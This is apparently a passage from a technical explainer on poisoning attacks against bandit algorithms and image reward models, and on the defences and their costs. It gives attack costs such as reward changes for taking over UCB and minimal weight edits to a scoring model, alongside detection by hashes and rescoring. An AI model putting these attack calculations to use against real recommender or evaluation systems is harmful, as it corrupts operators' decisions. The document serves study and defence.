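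This explains why the defence that Hosseini and colleagues tested works. Randomly shuffling the first T/2 entries of the log before running the bandit substantially reduced the attack's success rate. But they describe the protection as partial. Going by the second row of the table, an attacker could defeat shuffling by planning for every possible order. This would take a change about seven times as large, which would still shrink as the dimension grew. Scoring new images would be more reliable, but it would lose the savings that made offline evaluation attractive.

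### Whether anyone would notice

The norm alone is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is, because it depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by √d and dividing all weights by √d leaves every score the same but makes the required weight change √d times smaller. Existing scorers use both scales. The code for a later LAION aesthetic predictor in pyiqa, a library of image-quality measures, scales each image's features to length 1. The difference between two average feature vectors then has length at most 2, so closing a gap of 0.5 in a linear scorer requires a weight change of at least 0.25, whatever the dimension. Another aesthetic scorer, in the perceptor library, scales features to length √d.

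A fairer measure is the size of the change relative to the original weights. If the weight vector in the tests on robust algorithms had length 1, as the theorem assumes, norms of 0.2 and 0.3 were changes of 20% and 30%. The relative change shrinks as the dimension grows only if the images differ in many directions. If ten thousand features mostly vary together, the attacker has little more freedom than with a few.

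Earlier work on image classifiers also shows that a minimal weight change can have obvious side effects. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) computes the smallest change that forces a classifier to mislabel chosen images. When the attack forced one error and used 1,000 images in its constraints, accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 99.5% to 98.7%. In a more demanding setting, accuracy fell to 29.7%. *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lets the attacker set a threshold for how hard the attack must be to detect, and counts an attack that misses it as a failure. Hosseini and colleagues' program has no such condition and minimises only the norm.

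In the example with 10,000 features, an operator who tested the altered model on new images would probably notice nothing, because the scores of new images hardly change. Rescoring the logged images with a trusted copy of the model would reveal the attack immediately, because the altered model lowered the score of the best generator's first image by 3.5 points, while scores normally vary by about 1.

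Comparing the files is simpler still. A catalogue entry on the attack, Promptfoo's *High-Dim Bandit Reward Hijack*, recommends checking downloaded weights against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does. A change of norm 0.005 is as easy to detect this way as one of norm 5. (The same entry notes that no independent reproduction of the results is documented.)

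Public weights alone also aren't enough for the attack, because the operator has to load the altered copy. The attacker must break into the operator's systems, take over the account that publishes the model, or persuade the operator to download a modified version. In the last two cases, a hash published alongside the file would match the altered weights, so the operator would need a hash recorded before the change or one from a source that the attacker doesn't control.

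## Defences and what they cost

A site can use a recorded hash to detect an altered reward model, but it has no similar check for ratings and clicks from strangers. Most defences are therefore designed to tolerate some false feedback, up to an assumed limit. The limit is usually a budget C on the sum of absolute changes to the rewards over the whole run. An algorithm that is given C can protect itself by exploring more, but the extra exploration reduces its reward even if nobody attacks.

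### Widening the bonus

Changes that add up to at most C can move the total of an arm's rewards by at most C. If the arm has N pulls, they move its average by at most C/N. UCB can allow for this by adding C/N to the exploration bonus:

robust index = μ̂ᵢ + 3σ√(log t / Nᵢ) + C/Nᵢ.

The true mean then almost always lies below the index, however the attacker distributes the changes within the budget. This holds even if the attacker sees each pulled arm before acting, because the argument depends only on the total size of the changes.

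To find the extra regret, suppose the algorithm pulls an inferior arm i. Its index must be at least as high as the best arm's, which is almost always at least the best mean. The arm's own average is at most its true mean plus the two margins, so its index is at most μᵢ plus twice both margins. Hence

Δᵢ ≤ 6σ√(log t / Nᵢ) + 2C/Nᵢ.

At least one term on the right must be Δᵢ/2 or more, so Nᵢ is at most the larger of 144σ² log T/Δᵢ² and 4C/Δᵢ. Each pull reduces expected reward by Δᵢ. The widening therefore adds at most about 4C to the regret for each inferior arm, whatever the gap, and a total of order KC for K arms.

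This example again uses arms A and B, with means of 0.6 and 0.4, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds. The attacker knows both means and wants UCB to pull B. The figures assume noiseless rewards, except in the third column, which gives a bound that allows for noise.

| Assumed budget C | Reward lost without an attack | Most that an attack within the budget can cost | Total change for a takeover, any reward allowed | Total change for a takeover, rewards from 0 to 1 |
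|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 25 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 22 | 58 | 11.3 | 26 |
| 100 | 130 | 284 | 101.3 | 179 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,240 | 1,001.3 | 1,590 |

The protection ends abruptly if the operator underestimates C. If the operator assumes a budget of 100 and an attacker changes the rewards by 100 in total, the operator loses at most 284. But an attacker who lowers A's first reward by 101.3 keeps A's index below 0.4 for the rest of the run, and the operator loses almost 200,000. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 rules out that single large change. The attacker then has to report a reward of 0 for each of A's first 298 pulls, for a total change of 179.

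### Why protection costs reward

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an algorithm guarantees a regret of at most R when nobody attacks, and R is no more than T/16, there is an environment with two arms in which an attack budget of 2R gives it linear regret. This explains how robust algorithms can exist despite Liu and Shroff's result that an attacker can take over any algorithm with logarithmic regret, because an algorithm that withstands a larger attack budget must have a weaker regret guarantee when nobody attacks.

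The factor of 2 is easy to derive for independent arms. Suppose arm 2's mean is Δ below arm 1's. To keep its guarantee, the algorithm can pull arm 2 at most R/Δ times. Now suppose arm 2's mean is Δ above arm 1's, and an attacker subtracts 2Δ from every reward for arm 2. The algorithm receives the same data as in the first case, so it still pulls arm 2 at most R/Δ times, although arm 2 is now the best arm. The attacker changes the rewards by at most 2R in total, and the algorithm loses Δ in almost every round.

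An algorithm that can withstand an attack budget of C must have a regret guarantee of more than C/2 when there is no attack. Robust algorithms meet this condition by exploring more. Widened UCB with a fixed C still has logarithmic regret, and Liu and Shroff's result applies to it because an attack budget that grows as log T eventually exceeds any fixed C. To withstand a budget that grows as √T, the operator must accept a regret guarantee that grows at least as fast.

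### Attackers who commit before the choice

The theorem assumes that the attacker sees which arm was pulled before making changes. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies an attacker who must fix the changes to all arms before the algorithm chooses. When C is known, the paper uses an elimination algorithm with the wider margins described above. When C is unknown, it uses random choice to dilute the corruption.

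Their algorithm runs several copies of an elimination algorithm, called layers, and picks one at random in each round. Slower layers are picked less often, and when one eliminates an arm, the faster layers drop it too. The Fast–Slow algorithm that failed against altered reward models is a version with two layers. A layer that gets a share 1/C of the rounds receives only about one unit of corruption in expectation, because the attacker can't know which rounds it will get. It also learns C times more slowly, so the regret is roughly C times the ordinary regret. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaces this factor with an added term proportional to C, again without needing to know C.

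An attacker who sees the pulled arm can defeat the layers. Once the fast layers have eliminated the best arm, only the slow layers still pull it, so the attacker can use the whole budget on those pulls. Xu, Wang and Singh argue in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that this attacker is the more realistic one, since a malicious user sees a recommendation before deciding how to rate it. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also distinguishes attackers who see the pulled arm from those who don't, and describes robust algorithms for the stronger kind as still largely unexplored.

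### Linear models

When arms share a parameter, one false reward can distort the predictions for every arm. Bogunovic and colleagues' Robust Phased Elimination limits this by working in phases, each about twice as long as the last. In each phase, it pulls a selected set of arms, each at least a minimum number of times, and averages each arm's rewards before fitting the parameter. It then drops arms whose predicted rewards fall below the best by more than a threshold that allows for the corruption. Each phase uses only its own data, so earlier false rewards don't affect later estimates.

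When C is known, the regret with d features and k arms is of order √(dT log k) + d^(3/2) C log T, ignoring smaller factors. No algorithm can avoid a term proportional to C, since an attacker could set every reward to zero for the first C rounds, leaving nothing to learn from in those rounds. When C is unknown, the algorithm is most cautious in the early phases, and its regret bound gains a term of order C².

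The version for unknown C gives little protection in runs of realistic length. Bogunovic and colleagues prove its bound only for budgets up to √T/(4d(log log d + 18) log T). With five features and a million rounds, this limit is about 0.2, less than the change from one falsified click. The limit reaches about 100 only at a trillion rounds.

LinUCB itself can be made robust by giving less weight to some records. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give a record with context x the weight

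w = min(1, γ/‖x‖), with the norm ‖x‖ taken with V⁻¹ as in LinUCB's bonus.

The weight limits the influence of records from directions in which the algorithm has little data, which have large norms and would normally affect the estimate most. If the attacker changes the reward in record s by cₛ, the prediction at a context x moves by the sum of wₛ(xᵀV⁻¹xₛ)cₛ over all records. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each term is at most ‖x‖ · wₛ‖xₛ‖ · |cₛ|, and the weight keeps wₛ‖xₛ‖ at or below γ. The total shift is therefore at most γC‖x‖, and LinUCB can account for this shift by raising the radius of its ellipsoids from β to β + γC. With γ = √d/C, the radius grows by √d, whereas without weights it might have to grow by C.

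Suppose d = 2, λ = 1 and C = 100, and an attacker adds 100 to the reward in the first record, whose context is (1, 0). Under ordinary ridge regression, this raises the first entry of the estimate by 50. Under weighted ridge regression with γ = √2/100 ≈ 0.014, the record has a weight of 0.014 and the same entry rises by only 1.4.

The weights also slow learning from genuine records. A standard bound limits the sum of w‖x‖² over all rounds to order d, ignoring logarithms. In rounds with reduced weight, w‖x‖² equals γ‖x‖, so the norms in those rounds add up to at most order d/γ. Multiplying this sum by a radius of order √d gives d^(3/2)/γ = dC. The regret bound of He and colleagues is therefore of order d√T + dC, again ignoring logarithms.

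Thompson sampling can use the same two ideas. For independent arms, Xu and colleagues (2024) add C/(N + 1) to the mean of each arm's distribution before drawing from it, which is the widened bonus in another form. For linear rewards, they use the weighted regression. If C is unknown, they set the assumed budget to about √T, as the table shows. This doesn't raise the order of the worst-case regret, which is already at least √T, but it noticeably increases regret in an easy environment. For A and B over a million rounds, assuming a budget of 1,000 raises the loss without an attack from about 6 to about 1,100.

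The table leaves out logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Attacker | Regret, C known | Regret, C unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, independent arms | Commits first | Ordinary regret + KC | About C times ordinary regret |
| Gupta and colleagues, independent arms | Commits first | Same as for unknown C | Near-ordinary regret + KC |
| Bogunovic and colleagues, linear | Sees the arm | √(dT) + d^(3/2) C | √(dT) + d^(3/2) C + C², for small C |
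| He and colleagues, linear | Sees the arm | d√T + dC | d√T if C ≤ √T |
| Xu and colleagues (2024), independent arms | Sees the arm | √(KT) + KC | √(KT) if C ≤ √(T/K) |
| Xu and colleagues (2024), linear | Sees the arm | d^(3/2)(√T + C) | d^(3/2)√T if C ≤ √T |

The proof for robust Thompson sampling with independent arms contains a constant of 72(e⁶⁴ + 5), or about 4 × 10²⁹, which makes the bound too large to be informative for any real run. Xu and colleagues therefore rely on simulations to show that the algorithm is practical. With five independent arms, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 25, the regret of ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling rose quickly under Jun and colleagues' attack, while both robust versions soon settled on the best arm. The version that isn't given C used an assumed budget of about 40, and in tests with larger attacks its regret rose sharply once the corruption passed a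 threshold.

In their linear tests, with five arms, five features and an attack budget of 200, LinUCB and ordinary linear Thompson sampling almost never found the best arm. Robust Thompson sampling did slightly worse than He and colleagues' algorithm when both were given C, and much better when neither was. The budget was almost three times √T, so the version for unknown C performed better than its guarantee. But both attacks came from earlier papers, and neither was designed for these algorithms.

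Varied users can provide some of this protection without deliberate exploration. Bogunovic and colleagues also study a greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm with the highest predicted reward. If contexts are diverse enough, ordinary use produces data in every direction, so an attacker can't hide an arm's true value by discouraging exploration. The greedy algorithm then has near-optimal regret under attack, with an added term that is also near-optimal, and doesn't need C as an input.

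### When the attacker swaps the arm

Whenever UCB picks an arm other than the attacker's target, Liu and Lai's attacker swaps it for the arm that looks worst so far, measured by average reward minus a margin of error. The recorded average of the arm UCB picked therefore falls towards the worst arm's mean. The attack cost is the number of swaps, and order log T swaps are enough to make UCB pull the target in every round without a swap.

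The attack needs an arm that is worse than the target. If the target is the worst arm, every swapped reward is on average at least as good as the target's, so the attacker can at best make the other arms tie with the target. Liu and Lai prove that in this case, over T rounds with K arms, a logarithmic number of swaps can't keep pulls of the other arms to order T^α, where α is below 9/(64K). For ten arms and ten million rounds, T^α is less than 1.3, so the formal result rules out very little. The tie suggests a stronger limit, because UCB divides its pulls about equally among tied arms, which would give the target a share of roughly 1/K.

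The defence MOUCB (maximum offset UCB) assumes that the attacker makes at most A swaps. Each swap changes the expected reward of one pull by at most the gap between the best and worst arms, so A swaps move an average over N pulls by at most A/N times that gap. The gap is unknown, so the algorithm first pulls every arm 2A times, uses the results to calculate an upper bound on the gap, and adds the resulting offset to each arm's bonus. The bonus for noise also has to grow by a factor of about √K, because the rewards recorded for one arm may come from K different distributions. The regret is of order log T or A, whichever is larger.

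Liu and Lai tested MOUCB on ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0 over ten million rounds. They allowed the attacker 2,000 swaps and set A to 3,000. MOUCB pulled the best arm almost as often as UCB did without an attack. The opening phase, which pulls each arm equally often for 60,000 rounds, has little effect on that count because it is only 0.6% of the run. But it loses about 27,000 in expected reward, while the regret bound for ordinary UCB in this environment is about 180 for the entire run.

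If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a site doesn't need a separate algorithm for this attack. A swap changes the recorded reward by at most 1, so UCB with C = A handles up to A swaps. MOUCB is useful when rewards have no known range.

### Whether random choice helps

Random choice protects well against an attacker who has to commit before seeing which arm is chosen, as with Exp3 against the observation-free attack. An attacker who sees each choice can still mislead randomised algorithms. Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling needs no more total change to the inputs, in order of magnitude, than his attack on UCB, because Thompson sampling also stops sampling an arm that looks bad enough. Attacks on ε-greedy need more total change because it keeps exploring at random, and Ma and Zhou's attack on Exp3 needs even more because Exp3 explores far more.

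These costs depend on how often the algorithm returns to an arm that looks bad, and randomness helps only when it makes those returns more frequent. The defence in the 2024 version of Zuo's paper is an extreme case of this. Since no algorithm can have sublinear regret against every attack of sublinear cost, Zuo measures success by the competitive ratio, which is the reward collected divided by the reward the best arm would have given. He presents two algorithms whose ratio can be made arbitrarily close to 1, as long as the total corruption is sublinear in T. They draw on smoothed analysis, which adds random noise to a problem's inputs, and on the quantal response, a model from behavioural economics in which people usually but not always pick the best option.

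Softmax, the standard form of quantal response, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the algorithm clips all rewards to between 0 and 1 and pulls each arm with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its average). Each arm then gets a fixed minimum share of the pulls, however bad it looks, so an attacker needs a total change proportional to T to keep an arm's average down. The results below are for A and B over a million rounds, with accurate averages and an attacker who reports 0 for every pull of A.

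| λ | Competitive ratio without an attack | Reward lost without an attack | B's share under attack | Total change to the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 53,800 | 88% | 71,500 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 23,800 | 98.2% | 10,800 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 3,600 | 99.97% | 200 |

A ratio close to 1 gives very little protection in a run of this length, although the corruption an attacker needs is still proportional to T. Without an attack, widened UCB with a budget of 1,000 loses less than the defence in the last row, and it withstands five times as much corruption. But the softmax rule doesn't require the operator to guess C, and its guarantee covers any sublinear attack in a long enough run.

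### Checking a few rewards

An operator who can confirm some rewards independently, such as by matching a reported purchase with a payment, doesn't need to assume a limit on how much the attacker changes the rewards. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2022) shows that verifying about log T rewards over T rounds restores logarithmic regret, however large the changes are. One of the paper's algorithms explores first and then commits to an arm. Another, Secure-UCB, decides which rewards to verify as it runs.

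If the operator has n verified rewards for each of two arms, the better arm has the lower average with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/4σ²). To bring this bound down to one in a million for A and B, the operator needs 14 verified rewards per arm. For clicks, with σ = 0.5 and the same gap Δ, the operator needs 346 per arm. With that many verified rewards, the operator can ignore all unverified feedback.

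Halving the gap between the arms' mean rewards quadruples the number of verifications needed, and the operator usually doesn't know the gap in advance. With a fixed number B of verifications, Rangi and colleagues' Secure-BARBAR algorithm has a regret of about the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where C is the total corruption and T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 verifications in a million rounds, this limits regret to the order of 10,000 even under unlimited corruption. The result assumes that the attacker commits to the corruption before the algorithm chooses an arm.

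### False contexts, fake records and altered reward models

A budget on reward changes doesn't directly apply to an attacker who alters something else, but a site can sometimes treat that attack as an equivalent change in rewards.

**False contexts.** Suppose a user's true context is x, the attacker gives LinUCB z instead, and the algorithm pulls an arm with parameter θ. The reward is ⟨x, θ⟩ plus noise, whereas a genuine context z would have produced ⟨z, θ⟩ plus noise. The false context therefore has the same effect on LinUCB as changing the reward by ⟨x − z, θ⟩. In the earlier example, where LinUCB received (−1, −1) for a user with context (1, 1) and the target's parameter was (0.4, 0.4), this change is 1.6. If no parameter vector is longer than S, context changes with a total length of M are equivalent to reward changes totalling at most SM. A robust linear algorithm designed to tolerate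 that much reward corruption can still learn the parameters.

Even an algorithm that knew every parameter exactly would pick the best arm for the false context z rather than the true context x, and the user could lose up to 2S‖x − z‖ in expected reward. A budget therefore limits the damage from occasional changes, but it can't help a user whose own device misreports the context at every visit. That user needs authentication of the data or limits on which contexts the site accepts.

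**Fake records.** If at most F of an arm's N records are fake and rewards have a range of R, the average of all N records differs from the average of the genuine ones by at most FR/N. Adding FR/N to the bonus corrects for this difference, but the usual bonus for noise is still too small because N includes the fakes. The algorithm has to calculate that bonus from N − F records, and treat an arm with F records or fewer as unknown. In the earlier example, 70 zeros lowered the average of an arm with 14 genuine records from 0.6 to 0.1. With F = 70, the correction adds 0.83, which is more than enough to keep the index above the true mean.

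The correction is impractical against the poisoned history that Zeng and colleagues describe, which has about 124,000 fake clicks and non-clicks in a run of a million rounds and ten arms. If F were that high, the correction would exceed the reward range for an arm with 100,000 records, so the algorithm would spend most of the run exploring. A site can do better by accepting feedback only on recommendations it made. A fake user can then only misreport the reward for the arm the algorithm has just chosen, and the ordinary budget C applies.

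**Altered reward models.** A small change to the weights can still produce a large C. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, a change of norm 0.036 moved one image's score by about 3.5. If every score could move that far, C would be about 350 over 100 rounds, and widening the bonus to cover it would make the algorithm explore for the entire run. Verification suits this case much better, since rescoring an image with a trusted copy of the model takes very little compute.
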